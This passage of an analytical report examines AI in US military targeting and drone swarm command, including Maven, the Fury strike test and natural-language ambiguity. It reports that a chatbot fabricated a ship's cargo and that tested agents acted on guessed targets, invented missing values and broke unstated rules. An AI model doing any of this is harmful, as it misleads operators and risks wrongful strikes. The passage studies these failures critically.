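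Over-reliance on Maven would not implicate a language model, because a ranking program can put an old record near the top of a list without one. Claude may have summarised documents about Minab, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. If it worked only from the main database, it could not have seen the analyst's remarks.

Albergotti argued in March that AI would be unlikely to make this sort of mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. That was a reasonable reply to people who had blamed AI simply because it was in use, but it is weaker as a claim about Maven, which recommended the site anyway. Checking targets against public information could still help. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Ordinary software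 could make that comparison, so the proposal supports better data checks more than a chat interface.

In one other episode, which the press reported that same September, a language model does appear to have been the source of the error. According to Torpey, an analyst in US special operations got a response from a chatbot stating that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The chatbot had fabricated the cargo, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. At Minab, by contrast, the false information came, as far as anyone has shown, from a database that people had failed to update.

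### The September hearing

Two days before Bloomberg's investigation appeared, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon.

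Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions that AI has helped to make, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They argued that people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets. In a June briefing, Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in more detail that AI lets forces attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that a military that chooses to shorten the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. It also argued that AI advice can degrade the judgement of the people who receive it.

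The Pentagon's position has to be inferred from statements made on other occasions. Cooper said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, defended AI at a Senate hearing on 30 April as an advantage in targeting and much else, saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Stanley told the House in May that Maven's engineers had built tools that "amplify human judgment", and that the question was now how to extend AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users, not whether it works.

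These replies do not answer the critics' objection. The critics accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt that the person has the time and information to refuse. Cooper's assurance is about who decides. Stanley's figures, if they are right, show that the process has become faster, which is already part of the critics' argument.

To show that targeting has become too fast for proper checking, the critics would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target before and after Maven, and nobody has published that. The Minab strike only partly supports their claim. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace reduced confirmations, but the outdated entry had gone uncorrected for years before the war, when there was plenty of time to fix it. A slower campaign with the same disconnected databases might also have hit the school.

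### Records that would show the interface's effect

Investigators could test most of this against records of how staff used the software. The most useful records would be the timestamped queries that staff or automated programs sent to Claude, the documents it received, and the text it returned. Investigators could compare the documents with the answer to see whether a summary left out a warning or added something false, and compare the target list before and after the answer to see whether anybody acted on it.

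For Minab in particular, investigators would need to know where each piece of data in the site's entry came from, why Maven recommended the site for the first day, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. With logs of when each reviewer opened the file, which images they viewed and when they approved it, investigators could measure the review time instead of guessing it. A single review time is hard to interpret on its own, so they would also want to know what share of recommendations reviewers rejected, and whether that share fell as the pace rose.

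None of these records is public. In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school, and whether a human had verified the target. As of 20 September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, citing its investigation. It has released totals for Maven's users, the targets struck and the time saved, but these cannot show what any one reviewer saw. It has not said whether Maven logs what staff ask a language model and what they do with the answer, in the way the Vincennes logged button presses.

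## Directing drones in plain language

The language tools in Maven mostly produce text for people to read, whereas an orchestrator produces commands for a group of uncrewed vehicles, which may include aircraft, boats and ground robots from different manufacturers. The Pentagon is interested in orchestrators largely because it is short of people. Ukrainian units use one operator per drone, and US commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

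### From one order to many tasks

In *Team Players*, Strachan quotes one order that the Pentagon wants such software to handle: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." An officer might give this order to a group of two surveillance aircraft and a drone boat.

To interpret the order, the orchestrator first matches "that vessel" to a track, perhaps the one the officer has just selected on the map, and turns the other words into limits, which are a distance of 20 km and no entry into areas that enemy radar covers. It then has to plan what each vehicle will do, because the order does not specify this. One aircraft could follow the ship while the second waits to relieve it, and the boat could relay their radio signals. Once the language model, or a separate planning program, has chosen these roles, ordinary software can calculate the routes and fuel.

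The officer looks at the plan on a map and approves, changes or rejects it. After approval, the orchestrator sends each vehicle its tool calls in the format that vehicle's software accepts. A one-sentence order may have become a dozen commands by this point, and few officers would read them all.

As the vehicles report their positions and fuel, the orchestrator compares them with the plan. If the ship turns towards a coast with radar stations, the plan no longer works and the orchestrator writes another. Designers face a difficult choice about whether the officer must approve the new plan. Having to approve every change would soon have the officer managing each vehicle again, which the orchestrator was supposed to prevent. But if the officer approves only the first plan, they may find an hour later that the vehicles are following a very different one. Strachan argues that people should state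 explicitly what authority the software has, limit it and be able to take it back, instead of letting the software infer it.

Unlike a system built on agents, "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction", according to researchers quoted in Defense One (2026). But these older drones also follow mistaken instructions exactly. In Cantwell's example, a drone with two hours of fuel obeys its program to circle for three. A good orchestrator might catch that mistake before take-off.

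### The Pentagon's $100 million contest

The Pentagon launched its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026. It offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into tasks for a mixed fleet, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a part of US Special Operations Command that works on large numbers of expendable drones. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants people to command drones in the plain language they already use with each other, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

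Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* gives two more sample orders from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names the vehicles and a standard formation, so carrying it out is mostly geometry. The other tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. This is much harder because the order stays in force for as long as the vehicles wait, and a person or program has to watch for approaching craft and decide which are threats.

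Companies could enter only before the first round of testing, which DIU calls a sprint, and those that fail a sprint are eliminated. They had to be ready to start within ten days of hearing that DIU had selected them. According to Manson, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, the organisers planned five phases over six months. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. The later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which could cover everything from take-off to the impact of a weapon. A company could therefore qualify on formations and routes, then use the same language interface in tests that involve targets.

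The contest has run well past its planned six months. On 19 November the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the department's uncrewed systems, said in the announcement that the companies and the military were building tools that "cut operator workload". The department gave no workload measurements and did not name a winner.

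### What the AI companies were willing to supply

OpenAI is taking part through two defence companies that the Pentagon selected, including Applied Intuition. That company's bid, which Bloomberg reviewed, limits OpenAI's technology to converting commanders' voice and other instructions into digital ones. Under the bid, the technology would not operate the swarm, connect it to weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials told Manson that they also wanted generative AI in general to be allowed to translate instructions but not to control the drones' behaviour. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, by contrast, expected to work on the whole project.

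How much the limit achieves depends on what counts as translation. Turning the word "left" into a change of heading is simple, but turning an order to shadow a vessel into tool calls also means deciding which vehicle goes where, unless another program does that. Even a system that only translates can send a swarm to the wrong place by writing the wrong coordinates. The limit would also be hard for OpenAI to enforce. Its spokesperson said that the bids used the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would ensure any use was consistent with its policies, but a partner can run an open model on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot see the orders.

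Anthropic proposed a somewhat larger role. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Claude would have translated a commander's intent and coordinated the fleet, without using AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. A person would have been able to monitor and stop the system. Anthropic, then in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, judged that the work would not cross its red line. The Pentagon did not select the proposal.

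Google got through the selection and then withdrew on 11 February. According to internal records described in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a repost of a Bloomberg story, the official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an ethics review. Google told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", with wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away* interprets the two decisions as distinguishing between selling general access to a model and building a particular weapon. If so, this distinction restricts what Google's engineers build much more than how officers use Gemini, since Google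 cannot see their requests on those networks.

### Losing the link after giving the order

Anthropic's assurance that a person could stop the system depends on a working radio link. The contest's rules assume that the link will sometimes fail because an enemy jams it or because hills and buildings block the signal. The orchestrator has to work with an intermittent connection, and may eventually have to run on equipment in the field without cloud access. A vehicle can therefore keep carrying out an order after the person who gave it can no longer change it.

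Suppose an officer approves an attack on a truck at 10:00, and jamming cuts the link to the drone at 10:02. At 10:04 the officer learns that a family has climbed into the truck and presses "cancel". The drone, which is due to arrive at 10:06, never gets the message. The map may still show its icon moving along the predicted route, with a note that the software has sent the cancellation. The officer could reasonably believe the attack is cancelled.

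DIU's guidance addresses this danger by requiring displays to give a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". A display that met the requirement would show when the drone last reported, mark its present position as an estimate, and distinguish a cancellation the software has sent from one the drone has acknowledged. A language interface makes this harder in one respect, because a fluent sentence like "I've told the drone to abort" sounds like success. The text on the screen would have to be as exact about the state of the communications link as the map is.

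Even a perfect display would not save the family in the truck, because a drone that loses its link follows instructions it received earlier, usually to continue, wait or return. Returning is normally safe for a camera drone. An attack drone that continues will strike on old information, but if it turns back, an enemy can defeat the attack by jamming it, so commanders have a military reason to prefer a drone that continues. Under the order about Line Bravo, a boat that has lost contact must decide by itself whether an approaching vessel is a threat. In the Air Force's procedure, analysts make that kind of decision when they fix a target, and they can ask for another sensor if they are unsure.

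### Scout AI's strike on a truck

The most detailed public example of an orchestrator used in an attack comes from Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024. In February 2026 it released a video of a test in which its software, Fury, directed a ground vehicle and drones at a closed military site in central California. One of the drones blew up an unarmed truck. Scout AI (2026) says the test used real hardware and no scripted control.

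The order passed through several layers of software. According to TechSpot, which draws on a Wired report, someone entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (numbers set during training) planned the mission. That model delegated tasks to smaller ones, of about 10 billion parameters each, aboard the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models sent commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The ground vehicle went to its waypoint and released the drones, which searched for the truck. One drone hit it and exploded. Another kept watch, according to NextGenDefense. Finally, Fury assessed the damage.

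Scout AI says that Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, and that it also reads the vehicle's technical documents and writes structured commands in the format the vehicle accepts. In the first method, which is unusual, the large model writes a sentence and a small model on the drone interprets it. Software therefore interprets the order twice, and the small model works from the large model's wording. Commanders approve a plan on a screen, but the company does not say whether they also see the messages between the models.

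Scout AI says that Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before carrying it out, and that a person remained "in the loop for supervision". TechSpot says that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention". Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody had to approve the strike again before the explosion.

By the company's account, the commander approved the plan before a drone identified the truck, and Fury then redirected the other vehicles and arranged the next steps autonomously. So the commander approved an attack on a vehicle that fitted a description, and the software decided which vehicle that was. In the launcher example, by contrast, the holder of engagement authority decided only after analysts had found and identified the launcher. The supervisor of the Fury test may have been able to stop the strike,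 but with seconds between finding the truck and hitting it, this would have required close attention and a good communications link.

Other designs have a human decide at a different point. In January the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks. The narrator says that the lead drone identifies what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, a person chose the specific targets and the software worked out only how to reach them. The two accounts differ so much that a viewer of the video could not tell which kind of control it shows.

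The Fury test shows that such a chain of models can work from start to finish on real vehicles outdoors, at least once. This is an achievement, since a failure in any layer would have ended the mission. The success rate is unknown because Scout AI has not said how many attempts it made. The test also provides little evidence that the system can tell one truck from another. In its statement, the company mentions no similar vehicles, civilians or decoys nearby, and an enemy would have good reason to use decoys. The company says that Fury can work with degraded communications but does not report any jamming during the test.

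Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by TechSpot, thinks the US needs to try AI in defence to stay competitive, but stresses that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. In February, the company estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. It raised $100 million in April and, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by OODA Loop, plans to start with logistics and move on to autonomous weapons "soon".

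One of Scout AI's tools may help with verification. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes how it matches engineers' spoken notes from field tests with each vehicle's video and sensor data, second by second. If the same record also included operators' orders and the models' messages, investigators could trace a wrong strike to the layer that caused it.

### Voice control without a language model

Soldiers can direct drones by voice without any language model. Primordial Labs, a company in Connecticut, makes voice-control software called Anura. At a demonstration in Virginia in early 2025, an operator with a headset and a push-to-talk radio told a small drone to climb 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal, and it did. The company's chief executive, Lee Ritholtz, told Military Times (2025) that Anura contains no large language models and runs entirely on local hardware.

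Ritholtz also says that Anura understands "truly natural language", in which people can express the same intent in many ways, and that systems based on memorised phrases are "doomed to fail". An earlier FlightGlobal report describes Anura as responding to pre-set vocal cues. The product may have changed between the two reports, or the reporters may have understood it differently. The difference affects safety because software with a fixed list of phrases can reject anything not on it, while software that accepts free wording has to guess more often.

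Anura has gone further into the Army than the other software discussed here. Its developer said in 2025 that it was supplying at least 8,000 licences for experiments and training. In *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, Roaten reports plans for trials with three types of small drone in the 10th Mountain Division and the 3rd Infantry Division. The Army does not appear to have published any results, so the best public evidence is still a handful of demonstrations. In one, an operator used a few voice commands to send a tiny drone around a noisy conference hall (Government Executive, 2023). Background noise is worth testing, but conditions in a conference hall are very different from those in combat.

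### Training, free hands and many vehicles

Advocates make three main claims for plain-language control, the first of which is about training. Ritholtz says that soldiers who use Anura can switch between drones without a course on each one's controls (UAS Vision's *Startup Figures the Best Way to Control Drones is Talking to Them*). This is plausible for simple flying, since most people can say "go up" sooner than they can find the right menu. But operators have to learn more than the controls. Someone who doesn't know how long a drone can fly, or what it does when the link drops, can still clearly order it to do something impossible, whereas a menu at least lists what the drone can do. Operators may also still need technical vocabulary, as the typed corrections to COA-GPT showed.

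The claim about free hands and eyes has better support. Soldiers in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, and most people talk faster than they type. In 2003, Draper and colleagues at the US Air Force's research laboratory had pilots fly a simulated drone while entering data either by hand or by voice. With speech, the pilots entered data about 40% faster and more accurately, and flew better. The researchers cautioned that a real control station is noisy and that voice commands might interfere with the crew's conversation. The tasks were also short and well defined, unlike an order to shadow a ship.

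Speech helps more with giving an order than with checking it. To catch a mistake such as choosing the wrong Mill Bridge, the soldier still has to look at a screen, and each additional vehicle adds more to look at.

The third claim is that one person could direct many vehicles. Ritholtz argues that menus and buttons "break down" when there are very many objects on the screen. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can usefully control. In its simplest form, it is the time a robot can work unattended divided by the time it takes to give the robot new instructions, plus one. If a drone works alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can manage five drones. If plain language cuts the attention needed to 30 seconds, the operator can manage nine. The number also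 rises to nine if instructions still take a minute but better autonomy lets each drone work alone for eight minutes.

So a demonstration in which one person directs a swarm cannot by itself show that the language interface caused the gain, because the drones' autonomy may account for most of it. Checking the plan also takes attention. An operator who saves 30 seconds by speaking and then spends 30 seconds comparing the plan with the map can again manage only five drones. The simple formula also overestimates how many drones one person can direct, because it assumes that only one needs help at a time. In a fight, several are likely to need it at once.

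The best evidence that one person can supervise a very large group of drones comes from an interface that did not rely on plain language. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied US military field exercises in which one operator with a virtual-reality display supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots. The operator chose tactics for groups of robots, and software worked out the individual movements. Estimates of the operator's workload, based on body sensors, repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the operator still completed the missions. This supports the Pentagon's hope of no longer needing one operator per drone. It also weakens Ritholtz's argument against graphical controls, at least when the software lets people command groups instead of single vehicles. To measure what plain language adds, the Pentagon would need to have operators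 command the same drones, with the same autonomy, through both a language interface and a good map display, and compare the number of wrong actions as well as the time taken.

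## How an ambiguous order becomes a wrong action

An operator can identify a truck by clicking on it on a map, but one who says "the truck" relies on the listener to work out which truck is meant. Freestone (2026) argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that this reliance makes ordinary language a poor way to command machines, however capable they become. The Australian Army published the paper but does not necessarily share its views.

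### Freestone's linguistic argument

Freestone defines communication as a sender's attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without force. Bees that signal the location of pollen share an interest with their sisters, so their signals are rarely ambiguous or deceptive. A cat that arches its back to look bigger is bluffing. Freestone thinks human language evolved for talking to both allies and rivals, which left it with plenty of room for vagueness. Speakers also save effort by leaving out whatever the listener can infer from the surroundings, the earlier conversation or a shared culture.

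Programming languages differ from conversation because people designed them to instruct machines. Each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell everything out. From the 1960s, many programmers expected these languages to grow closer to English until anyone could use them. That did not happen, and according to Freestone, writers on the subject most often blamed ambiguity, followed by dependence on context. Military communication falls between the two. Training and procedure make it more explicit than conversation, but it still depends on what soldiers already know.

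The evolutionary story is weaker than the rest of the argument. Commanders do not try to deceive their own drones, and short words would probably have several meanings even if nobody had ever lied, because reusing them is efficient. The argument requires only that the words of an order often do not settle what the speaker wants. If that is right, even a better language model cannot work out what the speaker wants from the words alone in those cases.

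Freestone uses five features of natural language from the psychologist Steven Pinker's popular book *The Language Instinct* to show what is missing. The most familiar is ambiguity. "Fire at the depot" can be a report of a blaze or an order to shoot, and software that receives reports and orders through the same chat window has to distinguish between them.

An order can also be ambiguous because it leaves out logical steps. Pinker's example is that elephants live in Africa and have tusks. A reader concludes that all elephants share one Africa but each has its own tusks. Similarly, a soldier who knows the equipment understands "The launchers have crews and a radar" to mean that each launcher has its own crew and they all share the radar. If there are six launchers, a program that plans an attack on the radar needs somebody to tell it whether to look for one radar or six.

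Co-reference is the use of different expressions for the same thing. In "A pickup has stopped beside a fuel tanker. Keep watching it", the word "it" probably means the pickup, but the drone's operator will want to be sure if the two vehicles drive off in different directions. Deictic words, such as "that", "here" and "now", depend on the speaker's situation. "Move that drone over here" is useless to anyone who does not know where the speaker is and what they are looking at. Officers can also use synonyms, ordering a crew to "hit", "strike" or "take out" a launcher. Software has to treat these as the same order, and also decide whether "deal with the launcher" means the same.

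Some of the five are harder than others for current language models. They handle synonyms easily, and with a few lines of conversation they can usually distinguish "fire" meaning a blaze from "fire" as an order to shoot. Skill with language helps least with "that" and "here", because the model also needs information about which track the officer has selected or where the officer is standing.

### Which guns?

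The Charge of the Light Brigade is the best-known case of an order whose meaning depended on where the reader stood. On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Russian troops near Balaklava captured several British guns on a ridge. Lord Raglan, the British commander, was watching from high ground and thought the Russians were about to take the guns away. He sent the cavalry a written order to advance quickly, go after the Russians and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns".

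Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was in the valley. He later told Parliament, in a speech defending himself recorded in Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*, that he could see neither enemy nor guns. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, where to attack and what to do. Nolan pointed to the far end of the valley and said, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!" According to the National Army Museum, the only guns the cavalry commanders could see were a Russian battery at the end of that heavily defended valley. The Light Brigade charged it under fire from three sides. IBTimes UK's *Errant junior officer to blame for disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade* puts the losses at 107 men killed, 187 wounded and 50 captured.

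The phrase "the guns" had an obvious meaning from Raglan's hill but a different one in the valley. Raglan later argued, in a letter printed in Hansard, that Lucan should have read the order together with an earlier one to recover the heights, which would have made it clear that he meant the guns on the heights. He also pointed out that the order did not contain the word "attack". Lucan replied that more than half an hour had passed since the earlier order and that he took the second to be new. The two men also had different texts of the earlier order. In Lucan's original, a full stop made "Advance on two fronts" an instruction to the cavalry. Raglan's copy lacked the full stop, so the phrase referred to the infantry. Lucan conceded that the slip might have been in the copy he had supplied.

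A member of parliament later said that nothing could be "more clear or precise" than Raglan's order (Hansard, *Case of the Earl of Lucan*). The order is clear to a reader who already knows which guns Raglan meant. Raglan knew this when he sent it, just as any officer rereading their own order before sending it knows what they meant. The sender is therefore a poor judge of whether an order is ambiguous.

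Lucan did ask for clarification, but it failed because Nolan, who answered him, had not written the order, and Lucan felt he had no time to send a question back to Raglan. In his letter to Raglan, also in Hansard, Lucan said he obeyed partly because Raglan, who had a better view, could see all the batteries and the enemy's position. Most of what we know about the conversation with Nolan comes from Lucan, who was trying to save his reputation, and Nolan was among the first to die in the charge. A letter by another officer, Frederick Maxse, blames Nolan for exaggerating the order. But even if Nolan was mostly to blame, an order that named the ridge would have been much harder for him to misdirect.

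### Readback, codes and fixed formats

Armies reduce misunderstandings with procedures such as readback, in which the receiver repeats an order word for word so that the sender can catch errors. Readback works well when words are misheard over a noisy radio, but it would not have saved the Light Brigade, because Lucan could have repeated every word correctly and still gone to the wrong guns. A back brief, in which the receiver explains in their own words what they are about to do, would have had a better chance, provided that Raglan heard it. If Lucan had told him, "I will charge the battery at the end of the valley," Raglan would have noticed the mistake at once.

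Brevity codes are single words with one agreed meaning. For example, a pilot who says "Winchester" has run out of ammunition. The codes remove ambiguity and save time, but only in situations that somebody anticipated when writing the list of codes.

Fixed order formats help prevent omissions. US and NATO forces use one called SMEAC, which stands for situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. An officer who had to fill in "situation" would probably have written where the captured guns were. But the format does not guarantee this, because an officer could still write "enemy removing the guns" without saying where they were.

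The most formal attempt to make orders unambiguous is the battle management language, an artificial language for orders and reports that both people and software can interpret. Freestone quotes Schade, Haarmann and Hieb, who worked on a grammar for one and made it a central requirement that the language be unambiguous. Such a language is especially valuable between allies who speak different languages, and for sending orders to simulations. But Freestone says that none yet works for all three kinds of communication: between people, between people and machines, and between machines.

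A tool call resembles an order in a battle management language, because the receiving software can interpret it in only one way. A language interface lets the officer give the order in ordinary words, which the model translates into a tool call. If those words are ambiguous, the model has to choose one meaning before it can fill in the fields, and the tool call does not show that there was a choice. Requiring officers to write in the fixed format themselves would prevent this, but the interface was supposed to spare them from learning that format.

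### "Destroy the blue truck 500m East of the airfield"

The following order is the kind that an orchestrator such as Scout AI's Fury is built to turn into a drone strike. It sounds precise because it gives an action, a colour, a distance and a direction.

An order to destroy "the blue truck" does not specify which truck to attack if there are two, or which shades count as blue. A thermal camera, which drones use at night, does not show colour. "Destroy" could mean burning the truck out or only stopping it from moving. The order also has no time limit and does not cover what to do if people are standing nearby or someone gets in. If the truck has left when the drone arrives, the drone could search for it, return to base or wait. If it waits and another blue truck parks there an hour later, the order fits that truck just as well.

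The location is also ambiguous, because "500m East of the airfield" could be measured from the airfield's centre or from its eastern end. Suppose the airfield has a single runway, 2,400 m long, that runs from west to east. The first reading gives a point on the runway, 700 m short of its eastern end, and the second gives a point 500 m past that end, so the two points are 1,200 m apart.

Most people, and perhaps a capable language model, would reject the point on the runway, since a truck there is on the airfield and not east of it. But map databases often store an airfield as a single point near its centre, and a program that looks up that point and adds 500 m will send the drone to the runway. Common sense does not settle every case. If the perimeter fence is 300 m beyond the end of the runway, measuring from the fence instead of the runway's end moves the target 300 m further east, and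 both readings are reasonable. A ten-degree difference between true and magnetic east would shift the point by about another 87 m.

If the drone goes to the wrong point and finds nothing, the operator loses some time but knows that something went wrong. The mistake is dangerous when there is a plausible target at the wrong point. A blue fuel truck on the runway would match the description, and the drone's report, "blue truck destroyed", would be accurate, so the operator couldn't tell from it that the drone had hit the wrong truck.

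### A rule for asking

The software could ask the officer a question before it acts, but it cannot ask about everything. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a test of agents from the company Scale AI, list three costs of asking. It interrupts a person, it delays the work and, if it happens too often, it wears out the person's patience. They suggest that an ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. For a military order, a simple version of the rule is to ask when

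*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the software has misread the order, *H* is the harm if it acts on the wrong reading, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose that hitting the wrong truck does 1,000 units of harm and that a minute's delay does 20, because the right truck might drive away. If there is a 5% chance that the software has the wrong truck, the expected harm of acting is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is more than 20, so the software should ask for clarification. It should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2%. If the drone only has a camera and a mistake only wastes fuel, doing 10 units of harm, the expected harm at the same 5% chance is 0.5, and the software should proceed without asking.

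The rule assumes that the officer's answer will clear up the misunderstanding. If there is only a 30% chance of this, as there might be when the question goes to someone in Nolan's position, asking prevents 15 units of expected harm and no longer justifies a delay that causes 20. The software should not necessarily fire in that case, because it could also wait for a better look, an option the rule leaves out. The rule also doesn't determine whether a 5% chance of killing the wrong people is acceptable. Choosing the values of *H* and *C* is a commander's decision more than a programmer's.

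A more serious problem is that the software has to estimate *p* itself. Suppose the real chance of a misreading is 5%, but the model estimates 0.5%. It calculates an expected harm of 5, which is less than the 20 from asking, and acts without asking. Over 1,000 such orders it would hit the wrong truck 50 times, causing 50,000 units of harm. Asking every time would have caused 20,000. A model that overestimates *p* asks so often that officers may start approving without reading.

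Raising *H* for weapons does not solve this. If the model has not accounted for the second blue truck, it sets *p* near zero, so even a large *H* leaves the product near zero. The rule therefore works worst when the model has missed an alternative, which is when a question would be most useful.

### Do models notice, and do they ask?

No public test appears to have measured how models handle ambiguous military orders, but researchers have tested ambiguous requests in office work, programming and general questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered without seeking clarification when simply asked the question. Giving them retrieved documents as background made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar behaviour in agents that use tools.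 In NoisyToolBench, a test published in 2025, agents tended to invent missing values for a tool call instead of asking for them.

The test most like the blue truck problem is in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents received 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old file or restarting a server. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without anyone approving their actions. When the instruction named one specific object, the agent affected a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, the figure was 75.1%. The agents picked something plausible from what they could see and acted on it.

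The agents barely took possible damage (*H*) into account, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to other people's systems and be irreversible. Ji and colleagues used small or cheap models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better. Their test is also harsher than a deployment in which a person approves each action.

Models do seem to respond to *C*. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts in each condition, the model asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy, and it benefited less from asking when it thought the user was busy. An officer in combat is much more like the executive. If these results from different models can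 be combined, which is uncertain, they suggest that an agent becomes less willing to ask when people are busy but no more willing when lives are at stake.

How often a model asks questions depends heavily on the set-up. In the *LHAW* tests, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% to 97% of attempts, depending on the type of work, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0% to 50%. On simulated office tasks, the rates were 87% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from the same collection and found rates of only 52% for GPT-5.2 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When these models did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the job, which for a drone strike could be after take-off.

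How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, one small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's agent software and in 10.5% with another program. Armed forces that test a model by itself will therefore learn little about how often it will ask in the finished interface.

The newest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks. The researchers removed or blurred either the goal, the background information or the constraints (the rules about what the agent must not do). With complete instructions, the agents finished the task and obeyed the rules in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but broke at least one rule each time.

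The 0% success rate is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can obey a rule it has never seen only by luck or by asking. But the agents rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions they did ask would have raised success to only 3.2%. When the goal was missing instead of a rule, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. The agents were evidently much better at noticing that they did not know what to produce than that they did not know what was forbidden. If this carries over to weapons, an agent is more likely to ask which truck is meant than what to do if someone is standing next to it.

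A vague phrase like "the guns" can also be worse than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, but when the phrase was deleted, they sometimes noticed the gap and asked about it.

Better instructions to the model do not seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) also reports that training made a mid-sized model better at judging when it needed help. Despite these improvements, connecting a weapon to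 an agent that misses one vague instruction in seven would still be worrying.

### Commander's intent is plain language too

The obvious objection to Freestone is that armies deliberately command people in ordinary language, because subordinates who know the commander's intent can adapt when the plan fails. A battle management language can easily express "reach the bridge by 0600", but "keep the bridge usable, because the villagers will need it to get home" would be hard to express in it. If people can follow the second order, ordinary language cannot be the whole problem.

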